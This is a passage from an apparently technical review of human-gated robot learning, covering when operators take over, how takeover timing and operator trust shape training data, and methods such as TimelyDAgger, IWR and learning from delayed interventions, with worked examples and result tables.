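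Risk can also change trust. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people used an automated car in a simulator, first in sunshine. The second drive was in heavy rain, with slight swerves and part of their pay apparently at stake, and people reported less trust, watched the road more and took over more often. Risk may not be the only cause, because everyone did the riskier drive second and the swerves also suggested poor automation. On a third drive, the car swerved into the next lane, and trust fell at once but later recovered fully.

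These results suggest that in human-gated learning, operators may change when they take over as the policy improves. They may come to trust the robot and step in later, or expect more of it and step in sooner. The formula in *Q-OIL* can't show which happens, because its parameters stay the same throughout training.

### Attention and reaction time

Operators may also miss a problem because they are busy with something else. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, asked 11 college students to supervise a simulated robot that collected groceries while they kept a cursor on a moving ball. When an obstacle blocked the robot's direct path to an item, their fitted model gives the probability that a person lets the robot continue as

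S(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7),

where T is trust and G is engagement in the ball task, which the researchers estimated from tracking performance. If T is 7 and G is 8.5, the person interrupts about 11% of the time. If G falls to 6, this rises to 25%, whereas a fall in trust from 7 to 5 only raises it to about 15%. When nothing blocks the path, interruptions are below 1% in all three cases. So people who are absorbed in another task interrupt less, but the model can't tell whether they are content with the robot or have stopped watching it closely.

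Driving researchers have measured reaction times more precisely. The closest parallel to human gating is a silent failure, in which the automation goes wrong without an alert. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* cites a study in which a crosswind pushed the car out of its lane. Drivers using automation took an average of 1.27 seconds to steer, compared with 0.69 seconds for manual drivers, and a second task added as much as 0.3 seconds. In another study, cited in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning.

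Reaction time also depends on how bad the failure is. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) added a constant steering error partway through a simulated bend and asked drivers to take over if necessary to keep the car on the road. Drivers took longer to respond to smaller errors. A memory task that required listening for certain letters also slowed them down. In about 14% of the trials analyzed, the driver had not taken over by the end of the 15-second trial.

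One explanation is that drivers add up the error they see over time and respond when the total reaches a threshold. Researchers had already applied this idea to braking. Suppose a car drifts from the lane center at a steady sideways speed v, and the driver adds up its distance from the center over time. After t seconds, the total is vt²/2. If the car drifts a quarter as fast, the driver takes twice as long to respond, but the car is half as far from the center when they do.

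## Early and late takeovers and what each teaches

What a robot can learn from a recorded takeover depends on how far it has gone wrong by the time the operator steps in. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path toward a tree. If the operator waits until just before the crash, the recording shows the robot how to avoid hitting a tree but not how to stay on the path, so the robot may keep veering off and needing a rescue.

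An operator who takes over before anything goes wrong shows how to get through the difficult part cleanly, but not how to recover from a mistake. The recording may also include a lot of routine work the policy could already do.

### A 200-step episode

Suppose a robot needs 200 steps to fetch a jar, unscrew the lid and put the jar away. Its policy can do everything except unscrew the lid, which takes place from step 120 to step 160. The operator takes over at some point and finishes the episode.

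| Takeover | Operator's actions per episode | Actions spent on the lid | Share | Lid actions from a budget of 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 1,440 |
| Step 110 | 90 | 40 | 44% | 3,200 |
| Step 140 | 80 | 20 | 25% | 1,800 |

By step 140, the robot has half unscrewed the lid and tipped the jar over. The operator spends 20 steps setting the jar upright, 20 unscrewing the lid the rest of the way and 40 putting the jar away. If the accident had also closed the lid, the operator would have to unscrew it from the start, which would take 40 of the operator's 100 actions. The penalty for a late takeover therefore depends on how much work the mistake undoes as well as how long it takes to clean up.

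The share of an operator's actions devoted to the difficult stage also depends on when that stage comes. If the lid were the last 40 steps of the task, an operator who took over halfway through the lid stage and spent 20 steps undoing damage would still devote half of their actions to the lid, compared with 20% in a full demonstration. If the lid came first, an operator who took over at the same point in the lid stage would devote only 10% of their actions to it, because they would also have to do the rest of the task.

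The table assumes that the operator never hands back control. If the operator handed it back at step 160, the share for a takeover at step 110 would rise from 44% to 80%. Part of the apparent disadvantage of taking over early therefore comes from keeping control too long.

The budget also leaves out the time spent watching. Collecting 7,200 actions from step 110 onward takes 80 episodes, or 16,000 steps of robot time, whereas full demonstrations take 7,200 steps. Both methods give 40 lid actions per 200-step episode, so an operator who has to watch the first 110 steps closely gets no more lid data per hour by waiting. Waiting does reduce the share of routine actions in the training data, and it lets the operator start from a state the policy reached by itself.

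### Six takeover times with equal amounts of data

In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested takeover times in simulation. They trained VLAs under a narrow range of conditions, then moved, rotated or replaced an object. Because they controlled the change, they knew which stage of the task it would affect.

In the timing study, the robot had to open a drawer, grasp an object and place it, and the change affected the grasp. An automated expert took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the task. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of the same policy on the data from each takeover step, using the same number of expert actions and the same training settings. The policy trained on immediate takeovers, which are in effect full demonstrations, succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 78% for the one trained on takeovers at step 80.

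That is a large difference for the same amount of data, although it comes from a single task. It measures how much taking over too early hurts. The best evidence in *TimelyDAgger* about taking over too late is its main comparison, which covers 15 combinations of task and base policy. The collection method called human-gated did worse than plain demonstrations in 12 of the 15. TimelyDAgger, in which the robot asks for help, did best in 13.

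| Base policy and task | Plain demonstrations | "Human-gated" | TimelyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, StackCube (green) | 49% | 29% | 81% |
| π0.5, OpenDrawer with changed grasp | 42% | 35% | 66% |
| π0.5, PickPlane | 0% | 63% | 81% |
| X-VLA, PickPlane | 72% | 35% | 84% |
| X-VLA, StackCube (green) | 58% | 76% | 67% |
| Average of all 15 | 49% | 47% | 70% |

The "human-gated" simulations involved no human. When the robot failed, a fixed rule handed control to a program written for that task, which was assumed to be able to finish from wherever it took over. The results therefore apply to human operators only to the extent that operators also wait for the robot to fail before taking over.

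Some people wait until progress has stalled, as in *Q-OIL*, but the participants McPherson and colleagues studied usually stepped in earlier than they had to. The failure rule probably resembles a patient or distracted operator more than a cautious one.

Plain demonstrations did better in 12 out of 15 comparisons, but their average lead was only two percentage points because they lost by a wide margin on PickPlane with π0.5. With X-VLA as the base policy, they won on the same task, so the best time to take over seems to depend on what the policy can already do.

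The drawer row appears to describe the same setting as the timing study, where immediate takeover also gave 42% success. If so, success was 42% with full demonstrations, 78% with takeovers at step 80, and 35% when the expert waited for failure. The 78% is also higher than TimelyDAgger's own 66%. A fixed takeover time can evidently work very well when researchers know in advance which stage will go wrong, but operators seldom know that when they start.

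### Evidence from real robots

Late takeovers looked better on a real robot. Zhao and colleagues had a two-armed robot pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a board they had moved. Human-gated collection beat plain demonstrations, though TimelyDAgger again did best. Plugging in the cable was the difficult stage and came last, so full demonstrations used much of the budget on picking up and passing the cable. Late takeovers used some of it on realigning the plug after a failed attempt, but little on anything else.

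This fits the arithmetic of the jar example, where a late takeover beats a full demonstration if the difficult stage comes last. But in the simulated drawer task, failure-triggered takeovers did five to seven points worse than plain demonstrations whether the change affected opening, grasping or placing. The cable results come from "selected sequences" of 30 consecutive trials per method, and that selection could favor one method over another.

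*AutoIntervene* provides a stronger test with a real operator. On seven two-arm tasks, the starting policies averaged 30.9% success. Ten more full demonstrations per task raised this to 56.0%, while two rounds of manual interventions raised it to 68.6%. The interventions took an average of 180 seconds of operator control per task, compared with about 465 seconds for the demonstrations.

Interventions did better on four tasks and worse on three, with 25 trials per policy on each task. They took two rounds to pull ahead, since the first reached only 45.7%. The operator could hand back control when the robot had recovered, unlike the expert in *TimelyDAgger*, who finished every task. Handing back control would have kept routine work out of the recordings even when the takeover was late. But *AutoIntervene* reports that manual handbacks often came later than necessary and that the extra actions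 diluted the corrections.

Human-gated data can therefore be better than extra demonstrations, despite the simulated results. *AutoIntervene* didn't vary the takeover time independently of other factors, so it can't show whether those operators would have done better by taking over sooner.

### Whether undoing a mistake is wasted effort

To judge data without training a policy on it, Zhao and colleagues use a measure they call the Target-Aligned Supervision Ratio (TASR):

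TASR = expert actions that match the target stage / all expert actions kept.

The target stage is the part of the task affected by the changed conditions. Zhao and colleagues mark it by hand in successful reference runs. Software then matches each recording to a reference, keeping the steps in order but allowing for differences in speed. An action counts toward the numerator if it falls in the target stage and the robot's state is within a set tolerance of the reference.

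The four collection methods' rankings by TASR and by success were compared within each of the 15 settings, and the correlation averaged 0.72. TASR also does fairly well at comparing just plain demonstrations with failure-triggered takeovers. The method with the higher TASR had the higher success rate in 11 settings, and in the other four the two methods' TASRs were within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

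But TASR is based on the assumption that recovery has no value if it takes the robot outside the tolerance. In the jar example, the 20 actions that set the jar upright count as waste, so a takeover at step 140 scores only 25%. If they counted as useful, this late takeover would score 50%, higher than the 44% for a takeover at step 110. A sound way of doing the task would also count as waste if it differed from every reference run.

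In another respect, TASR rates late takeovers too highly, because it covers only recordings in which the expert succeeded. If half the takeovers at step 140 came too late to save the task, the operator would have to do more work to collect the same amount of usable data, but the ratio would not change.

*RaC* argues for recording recoveries. Its operators step in when failure looks imminent, move the robot back to a familiar state, and demonstrate the current part of the task from there. The first movement is often a step backward, which is useful because returning to a good starting position is usually easier to learn than completing a precise action. For example, a shirt can start almost anywhere on the table, but the robot has to get it properly onto the hanger.

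A policy that has learned to go back after a failed attempt can try again. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the policy succeeds within two attempts 84% of the time and within three about 94% of the time. Ordinary demonstrations rarely include such recoveries. *RaC* found them in only 3.68% of episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations.

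On three two-armed tasks on real robots, including hanging a shirt and sealing a container, *RaC* did better than both full demonstrations and HG-DAgger-style corrections. This is evidence that recovery data can be worth collecting. It is not evidence that operators should wait for an accident, because *RaC*'s recoveries begin before the failure is complete and lead back to a state already covered by the policy's training data. Setting a fallen jar upright is a harder skill, and the policy will need it less often once it has learned to hold the jar steady.

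### The cost of delay

Zhu and colleagues studied delay directly, using a model in which operators add up errors over time, like the drivers in the previous section. Let c* be the operator's own sense of how bad each action is. The operator takes over at step t when

c*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c*(s_t, a_t) > α.

The sum runs over a recent window of w steps, and α is the delay threshold. An attentive operator has a low α and reacts to small errors. A distracted operator, or one who trusts the robot to correct itself, has a higher α and reacts only after more error has built up. A single serious error can exceed even a high threshold immediately.

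To isolate the effect of delay, they trained HG-DAgger on three equal-sized datasets from a simulated humanoid, with low, average and high delay. The humanoid was too hard for people to control, so a trained policy acted as the expert, and they measured the learner's error as the squared difference between its action and the expert's. The average reward was 4165 with low delay, 3714 with average delay and 3343 with high delay, about 20% less than with low delay. Runs also ended early about three times as often with high delay as with low.

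At least for this humanoid, the policy evidently lost more from missing the earlier corrections than it gained in robustness from late interventions, which start from a wider range of bad states. The expert was simulated and always knew what to do, so the result doesn't account for the poor first movements people make when they take over in a hurry.

The humanoid result is compatible with the timing study in *TimelyDAgger*, where waiting until step 80 gave better results than taking over immediately, because the two experiments compare different ranges of takeover times. An immediate takeover in the drawer task comes well before the difficult stage, while even a low-delay takeover on the humanoid comes after the policy has made some error. In the jar example, the drawer experiment is like comparing step 0 with step 110, and the humanoid experiment is like comparing step 125 with step 150.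 Both results are consistent with a best time around the start of the difficult stage, as are the poor results of failure-triggered takeovers in *TimelyDAgger*.

The best moment to take over may still differ between tasks. In a task with distinct stages, an operator can anticipate trouble and take over just before it. A humanoid keeping its balance has no such stages, so the earliest useful sign may be the first small error. Similarly, in the example of the car drifting out of its lane, a takeover at offset 1 fills the gap in the data, which a takeover at the center would not do.

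### Finding the mistake behind a late intervention

When an intervention is late, the mistake that prompted it is among the earlier steps, mixed in with harmless actions. Software that treats all of those steps as bad will penalize the harmless ones too. Zhu and colleagues' method, *Learning from Delayed Interventions*, has operators estimate how late they were and uses the estimates to infer which actions were harmful.

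Operators choose from four levels, and they can do so after all the driving is finished:

1. The robot made a minor mistake, such as slowing slightly.
2. It made a serious mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
3. It was in a critical state and needed help immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or the operator took over but could not prevent the crash.

The software then compares pairs of short driving segments. Suppose segment A led to an intervention when the operator's threshold was level 3, and segment B led to none when it was level 2. A's total error must be above 3, and B's can't be above 2, so A was worse. If the threshold during B had been level 4, the comparison wouldn't show which segment was worse, because B could contain more error than A without triggering an intervention.

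A neural network learns a cost c(s, a) for each action from these comparisons. If C_A and C_B are the network's total costs for the two segments, the probability it gives to A being worse is

e^{C_A} / (e^{C_A} + e^{C_B}).

For totals of 3 and 1, this is about 88%. Training raises the probability of the comparisons the operator's answers imply. No one has to mark the exact mistake, because an action that also appears in many segments without interventions tends to get a low cost, and one that appears mainly before interventions tends to get a high one.

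Comparisons alone don't determine the costs well, so the network also trains on the operator's actions with random noise added. For each altered action, it is trained to predict a cost equal to the size of the noise. Finally, the policy learns to copy the operator where there are human actions and to keep the predicted cost low everywhere, including on the steps before the takeover. It can therefore learn what to avoid in states where nobody showed it what to do.

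On the humanoid's high-delay data, this raised the reward from 3344 to 3863, recovering a little over 60% of the reward lost relative to low-delay data. Using only the noise part raised it to 3587, so nearly half of the improvement needed no information about when the expert intervened.

People supervised the driving experiments, which used three simulated traffic scenes:

| | HG-DAgger | Learning from Delayed Interventions |
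|---|---|---|
| Highway: average distance, in simulator units | 510 | 928 |
| Highway: drives that ended early | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout: task completed | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout: drives that ended early | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection: task completed | 52% | 51% |
| Intersection: drives that ended early | 45% | 40% |

A drive ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. The gain was largest on the highway, where the researchers had also collected the most interventions, more than 2,200. At the intersection, stuck traffic often blocked the road, which limited how many drives any method could complete. With Expert Intervention Learning, an earlier method that assumes operators intervene promptly, every highway drive ended early.

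The delays were partly deliberate. Zhu and colleagues gave operators a target level for each drive and raised it as the policy improved, to imitate growing trust. Operators then reported the level at which they had actually intervened. When the software used the targets instead of the reports, the share of highway drives that ended early rose from 34% to 58%. This is still better than HG-DAgger, but the increase shows how much the method relies on operators judging their own lateness honestly and reasonably accurately.

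Other methods need no such report, but they make stronger assumptions. *Res-HIL* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward on the steps before a takeover, and the penalty i steps back is

λρ^i,

where λ is its full size and ρ, which is at most 1, sets how fast it fades. With ρ = 0.8, an action ten steps before the last autonomous one gets about a ninth of the full penalty. This suits an operator who reacts quickly. If the real mistake came ten steps earlier, most of the blame falls on the wrong actions.

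According to the 2026 paper *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, if an operator rescues an episode and the software marks all of it as a success, including the steps before the takeover, the policy learns to repeat the mistakes that made the rescue necessary.

### Teaching the robot about errors it did not make

Early takeovers, by contrast, prevent dangerous states from occurring, so the data lacks them. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) fills this gap with predictions. Once a second, its interface shows where a simulated car will go over the next ten steps if it repeats its current action. A person who sees the predicted path end in a crash takes over before the car gets there.

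Suppose the car's action is to drive straight toward a parked car, and the driver steers left. Cai and colleagues assume that steering left would also have been better than going straight in each of the next L predicted states, s̃. For each one, the training loss is

−log σ(β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃)),

where a_h is the driver's action, a_n is the policy's, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the policy becomes more likely to steer left than to go straight. The policy also copies the driver's real actions in the usual way.

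Choosing L involves the same kind of trade-off as choosing when to take over. A small L means the training data cover few of the dangerous states, while a large L makes the copied correction less accurate, since a car much closer to the obstacle may need to brake or turn harder. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall with one term for each problem. In the driving experiments, success was highest at L = 4 (0.4 seconds).

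With a human driver, the method reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, of which the human controlled 29%. The best of the other methods reached 46%. A separate test with a trained network as the expert shows more clearly that the gain came from the loss on predicted states. Adding that loss raised the success rate from 42% to 81%, although the expert supplied slightly fewer actions.

This is good evidence that early takeovers can teach more than their recordings contain, but it all comes from simulation and depends on a usable forecast. A simple model of how a car moves worked almost as well as the full simulator, at 78%, but predicting what happens when a gripper squeezes a soft bag is much harder.

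If the robot has already gone too far, it can also be moved back before the operator takes over, as in *ARMADA* (2025). Over three rounds, *ARMADA*'s success rate rose by an average of 25.9%, more than four times the improvement from Sirius, a method that gives human corrections extra weight but does not rewind. The difference was especially large for hanging a mug on a holder. If the robot misses the holder, the mug may fall on its side, and even a human operator then finds the task difficult. The two methods also differ in other ways, but *ARMADA* did worse without rewinding.

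A simulator can restore the objects as well as the robot, so the starting point for a correction can be chosen after the episode. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, 2026), an AI model reviews each failed run and chooses where a correction should start. In one mode, it picks the earliest state where a useful correction is still possible. In another, it looks for up to three complementary starting points, such as one for preventing the mistake, one for correcting it early and one for recovering from it. The model must base each choice on evidence available by that point in the run, so it can't use hindsight to pick a state where nothing looked wrong.

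An automated teacher then demonstrates from the chosen states. In one test, the resulting policy succeeded in 88 of 100 scenes, compared with 78 after the same amount of extra training on the original data. That comparison doesn't show which states helped most.

Another option is to vary the takeover time instead of looking for the best one. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for software-writing agents by choosing the takeover point at random and moving it later as training goes on. A mix of times would give a robot both avoidance and recovery data. But the timing study in *TimelyDAgger* used a single takeover time for each dataset, so it can't show whether a mix would work better than always taking over at step 80.

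### When waiting costs a collision

All these comparisons measure operator actions or success rates, and none accounts for damage. In the driving experiments of Zhu and colleagues, operators sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. In a simulator, such a crash does no physical damage and can even be useful. When the researchers added drives without any supervision and labeled the ones that ended early as level 4, the share of highway drives that ended early in testing fell from 50% to 34%.

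Collecting the same data with a real car would be unacceptable. Even with a robot arm, small risks add up. If one in 20 takeovers at step 140 of the jar task comes too late to prevent a breakage, the 90 interventions in the 7,200-action budget will result in four or five broken jars. Taking over at step 110 avoids most of that risk and also provides more data on the lid, so in this example it is better for both safety and learning.

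The reasons for taking over early and for waiting conflict when the operator doesn't know where the policy will fail. An operator who always takes over at step 110 never sees the policy try the lid, so they can't tell whether it still needs help, and the policy's own mistakes with the lid never enter the data. Letting the policy continue would show whether it needs help, but would risk an accident.

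How long an operator waits should therefore depend on how much harm an error would do. An operator can let a robot misfold a towel and learn something from watching, because the towel can be unfolded. Near people, traffic or fragile objects, it makes more sense to take over at the first sign of trouble and let the policy make informative mistakes in a simulator, if a good enough one exists.

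## How operator judgment selects the states in the training data

An operator who steps in at the first sign of trouble and one who waits for real danger will produce different training data from the same policy. Neither sets out to choose the robot's training examples, but every takeover adds states to the dataset and every decision to hold off leaves some out. In effect, the operator is a sampling rule:

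share of state s in the corrections ∝ (how often the robot visits s) × (chance that the operator is in control there).

Liu and colleagues define the distribution of their stored data in much the same way, except that a calculated rule decides who is in control, so the chance of a takeover in a given state is always 0 or 1. A probability between 0 and 1 fits human operators better, because a person may take over in a given state one day and not the next.

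### A cautious operator and a tolerant one

Suppose a cup-stacking robot makes 10,000 state visits. In 8% of them the situation is doubtful, such as when the gripper is slightly off center, and in 2% it is dangerous, such as when a cup is about to fall. The other 90% are routine, and operators don't touch the controls.

| State | Visits | Cautious operator's corrections | Tolerant operator's corrections |
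|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubtful | 800 | 640 (takes over in 80%) | 80 (takes over in 10%) |
| Dangerous | 200 | 200 (takes over in 100%) | 180 (takes over in 90%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 840 | 260 |
| Doubtful share of corrections | | 76% | 31% |

The cautious operator's data are mostly about small misalignments, and the tolerant operator's are mostly about emergencies.

The table treats the number of visits to each state as fixed, but a takeover changes which states the robot visits next. Suppose every dangerous state develops from an uncorrected doubtful one, and a quarter of uncorrected doubtful states turn dangerous. The cautious operator leaves 160 doubtful states uncorrected, so 40 dangerous ones arise, and 94% of the corrections are made in doubtful states. The tolerant operator leaves 720 uncorrected, which leads to 180 dangerous states and 162 corrections in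 them. The cautious operator now records about a quarter as many corrections in dangerous states as the tolerant one, despite correcting every dangerous state that arises.

Teams can select states a second time when they choose which recordings to keep. The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* stores only successful trajectories. If rescue attempts in the table succeeded from 95% of doubtful states but only half of dangerous ones, this filter would discard half of the attempts from dangerous states and raise the doubtful share of the tolerant operator's data from 31% to 46%.

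### Corrections gather at bottlenecks

The operator's selection of states can be useful. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) defines a bottleneck as a part of a task where only a precise sequence of actions makes progress, such as pushing a pod into a coffee machine. Operators tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. The timing of their interventions therefore indicates where the task is hard, and their actions show how to get through it.

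"Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation" describes training as two alternating steps. The operator improves the dataset by intervening while the policy stays fixed, and the software then fits a new policy to that dataset. HG-DAgger trains only on the operator's steps. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), the method the paper introduces, also keeps the robot's steps but draws half of each training batch from the operator's. If the operator controlled 10% of the steps, each of those counts nine times as much as one of the robot's. Training on the robot's steps keeps the new policy close to the old one, so that it still reaches the states the operator corrected instead of making new mistakes.

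In simulated tests, operators steered a robot arm by moving a smartphone. Each operator began with 30 demonstrations, then did three rounds of interventions. The comparison dataset, which had extra demonstrations instead of interventions, contained about the same number of human-controlled steps.

| Training | Threading a rod through a ring, one operator | Coffee machine, three operators |
|---|---|---|
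| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

With HG-DAgger, focusing the operator's effort on bottlenecks worked little better than collecting extra demonstrations on one task and no better on the other. Mandlekar and colleagues also trained IWR and HG-DAgger on each other's data. Swapping the method changed success by 6 to 16 percentage points, compared with at most 6 for swapping the data, so most of IWR's advantage came from how it used the data rather than from better data.

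Giving corrections half of the batch does not always help. Sirius also does this, and it reached 78.8% and 71.6% on the two simulated tasks of Ai and colleagues, compared with 92.8% and 90.0% for HG-DAgger.

Ai and colleagues measured the bottleneck pattern, which Mandlekar and colleagues offer as an intuition. They divided each episode into 50 parts and calculated how much of each part the operator controlled. When the robot was boxing books, operators had largely stopped intervening around the book pickup by the fourth round, but interventions still peaked when it picked up the basket, which takes both grippers. When it was preparing breakfast, operators no longer had to help with the drawer and the first piece of bread but still helped with the second, smaller piece.

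Each new policy visits different states, so operators' corrections cover different states too. In simulation, Ai and colleagues compared four rounds of 25 episodes, with retraining in between, against 100 episodes collected with the original policy. Success was 3.6 points higher with the four rounds on one task and 10 points higher on the other. Without one unusually poor set of test runs, the 10-point gap shrinks to 3.5 points. Mandlekar and colleagues found a gain of about seven points from repeated rounds on the coffee task and no clear gain on threading.

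### States that nobody corrects

Selection helps when operators are most likely to take over where the policy is weakest. It does harm where the policy is weak but operators almost never take over, because collecting more data in the same way will not fill the gap. This happens when the car drifts through offsets 1 and 2 uncorrected.

Unnecessary takeovers usually do less harm than missed ones. Wang and colleagues point out that an unneeded correction still shows what the task requires, while a missed one can lead a robot to treat a failure as correct behavior. In the cup example, the cautious operator may waste some effort on misalignments the policy would have fixed by itself, but the tolerant operator leaves 90% of the doubtful states unlabeled.

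Operators miss some mistakes because the robot appears to be working normally. In one of the tunnel recordings that Jiang and colleagues used, the robot reached a junction and chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short, unexplored one. It was moving normally, and only a few people noticed and corrected the mistake. People could intervene only once, and this mistake came near the end of the mission, so anyone who had stepped in earlier could not correct it.

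In another scenario, novice and intermediate users directed the robot into a narrow tunnel without realizing it would struggle there. In human-gated learning, that choice would enter the training data as a correction, and collecting more data from the same people would reinforce the mistake.

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan add tiredness, carelessness and network delays to the reasons people misjudge when to step in. They also describe software that had learned from human interventions to detect failures, but signaled for a person to take over a simulated car that was driving safely. They think people had been too cautious near hazards and the software had learned this bias from them.

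### Differences between operators

To see how much operators differ, Ai and colleagues had three people with varying experience train a robot arm to hang a mug. Each person supervised three rounds of 25 episodes. The published figures for later rounds are cumulative, so the last column of the table estimates those rounds alone, assuming that all three rounds took about the same amount of time.

| | Share of time in control, round 1 | Rounds 1–3 combined | Estimate for rounds 2–3 |
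|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 16.1% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Second operator | 34.6% | 19.9% | 13% |
| Third operator | 16.4% | 14.7% | 14% |

The second operator was in control about twice as much as the others in the first round, but the difference largely disappeared in the later rounds. This operator may have taken over more often at first or taken longer over each correction. The shares do not show which, or whether the three operators corrected the same states.

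By the end, 40–55% of each operator's episodes had no takeover. This share is an imperfect measure of progress, because a tolerant operator will let more episodes finish even if the policy has not improved.

When several people correct the same robot, each also affects what the others see. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulated three users with different preferences, for example about which of two gaps in a wall the robot should use, then reran the training without one of the users. The others intervened in somewhat different places and for somewhat different reasons when that user was present, but no more often. The effect was small, and it disappeared when each user did all their sessions in a row.

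The order of training mattered more. The simulated robot's single policy was fine-tuned after every session, and replaying the same sessions in a different order produced a noticeably different policy. Training this way may give extra influence to the operator who goes last. Retraining from the same starting point on all operators' data, as Ai and colleagues do, avoids this.

Pathak and Krishna also tried to trace behavior back to individual users, using a log of corrections and training updates. With three users, one of them clearly harmful, they identified the harmful user in 85–95% of runs. With six users whose preferences varied at random, they ranked the users' influence no better than they could have by counting each user's corrections.

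### Drift as the policy improves

In Ai and colleagues' main experiments, which covered eight tasks, the operator's workload fell in every round. Between the first and fourth rounds, takeovers per episode fell by 63.4%, the share of time under operator control by 69.5%, and the total duration of takeovers per episode by 72.0%.

A change in the operator could produce a similar drop. If the cautious operator in the cup example became as tolerant as the other one, corrections would fall 69%, from 840 to 260, without any change in the policy. Such a change probably doesn't explain most of the drop Ai and colleagues saw, because their final policies succeeded at least 90% of the time without help. But a team that tracks only how often people intervene cannot tell whether the robot improved or the operator became more tolerant.

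Some evidence suggests that operators do relax. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), search-and-rescue operators described going from managing their robots closely to trusting them. One recalled a takeover that had made robots roll over and damaged their hardware. The same operator said the robots had become much more capable over the previous six to 12 months, so at least some of the extra trust was justified.

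*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) reports that operators who better understood their system switched its level of autonomy less often and performed better. Trust rose over five trials when both the robot and the operator could switch the level, but the increase was not statistically significant when only the operator could, an arrangement closer to human gating.

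Operators can also drift toward intervening more often. In the model that Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted to their data, a successful attempt raises trust, while a failure or an interruption by the person lowers it, so one takeover could make the next more likely. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues became more reliable with practice, missing fewer of the necessary corrections in the second half of the session than in the first.

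### Ways to improve the sample

Using several operators is the simplest remedy, since a state then goes uncorrected only if all of them overlook it. But the combined data mostly reflect the judgment of whoever intervenes most. If the cautious and the tolerant operator each supervise half of the 10,000 visits, the cautious one supplies 420 of the 550 corrections. Operators who watch the same camera view may also miss the same problems, such as a gripper squeezing too hard.

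Written rules could make operators more consistent about when they take over. Korkmaz and Bıyık showed their ten participants three runs of the initial policy but gave no instructions on how often to intervene. In Zhu and colleagues' work on dexterous robot hands, operators take over when they expect the robot to fail or cross a safety boundary. A rule like this makes people act like the tolerant operator, because many doubtful states do not look like impending failures. The system partly compensates by rolling the robot back to an earlier pose, so the correction can begin in a doubtful state.

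A stricter rule could specify the doubtful states. For example, operators could be required to take over if the gripper is more than two centimeters off center when it starts to close. Such a rule would cover only the problems its writer anticipated. Researchers could test such rules by giving different ones to similar groups of operators supervising the same policy, then comparing the states they correct and the resulting policies.

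Teams can also create the difficult states deliberately. In *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026), the robot executes a combination of the demonstrator's actions and those of an "inoculation policy", so the person corrects the policy's mistakes throughout the recording and doesn't have to decide when to take over. *IntervenGen* (2024) starts from a few human interventions and generates more, using the policy to produce new mistakes and replaying recorded human movements to recover. The resulting data covers many more mistake states, but the recoveries still come from the few that people demonstrated.

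Planning a robot's failures in advance also lets researchers measure how often operators notice them, because the researchers know when the robot is going wrong. Wang and colleagues did this, so they could tell that people missed more of the necessary corrections with the weak robot than with the competent one.

Random checks can find problems that nobody thought to set up. The software pauses the robot at random moments, or replays random clips later, and asks the operator what the robot should do. Replaying clips gives the operator more time to judge. But random checks yield few labels for rare states. If the software checked 2% of the 10,000 visits, it would collect about 180 labels in routine states, 16 in doubtful ones and four in dangerous ones. Even if those 200 checks found no mistakes, up to about 1.5% of steps could still be wrong, at the 95% confidence level. Checks can catch a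 mistake that the operator missed while distracted, but probably not one that the operator wouldn't recognize as a mistake.

The last remedy is to reweight the collected corrections by dividing each one's weight by the chance that the operator would take over in that state. In the table at the start of this section, the tolerant operator's 80 corrections in doubtful states would each count ten times, and the 180 in dangerous states about 1.1 times. The weighted totals then match the original 800 visits to doubtful states and 200 to dangerous ones. The same calculation works for the cautious operator.

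The restored numbers are less reliable than they look. With such unequal weights, the tolerant operator's 260 corrections give averages about as precise as 122 equally weighted corrections would, while the cautious operator's 840 are equivalent to about 833. The chances of takeover must also be estimated, and even the best model in *Q-OIL* predicts individual interventions poorly.

Reweighting must also account for the dangerous states that the operator prevented. The cautious operator's takeovers reduce these from 200 to 40. The operator always takes over in a dangerous state, so dividing by the chance of a takeover there leaves the number at 40. But the robot reached each of those states only because the operator held off in the doubtful state before it, which happens 20% of the time. Dividing by that 20% as well brings the number back to 200. In a long episode with many such decisions,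 the weights can become so large that a few corrections dominate the training.

Matching the robot's visits exactly may not even be desirable, since operators who concentrate on bottlenecks put their effort where the policy needs it. Reweighting is most useful for states that operators correct too rarely. It can't help with states they never correct, such as the 9,000 routine visits in the cup example, because there is no correction to give extra weight to. If the policy sometimes makes a mistake there, the team has to check at random or deliberately set up a failure to obtain a correction.

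## Reading the operator's silence as approval

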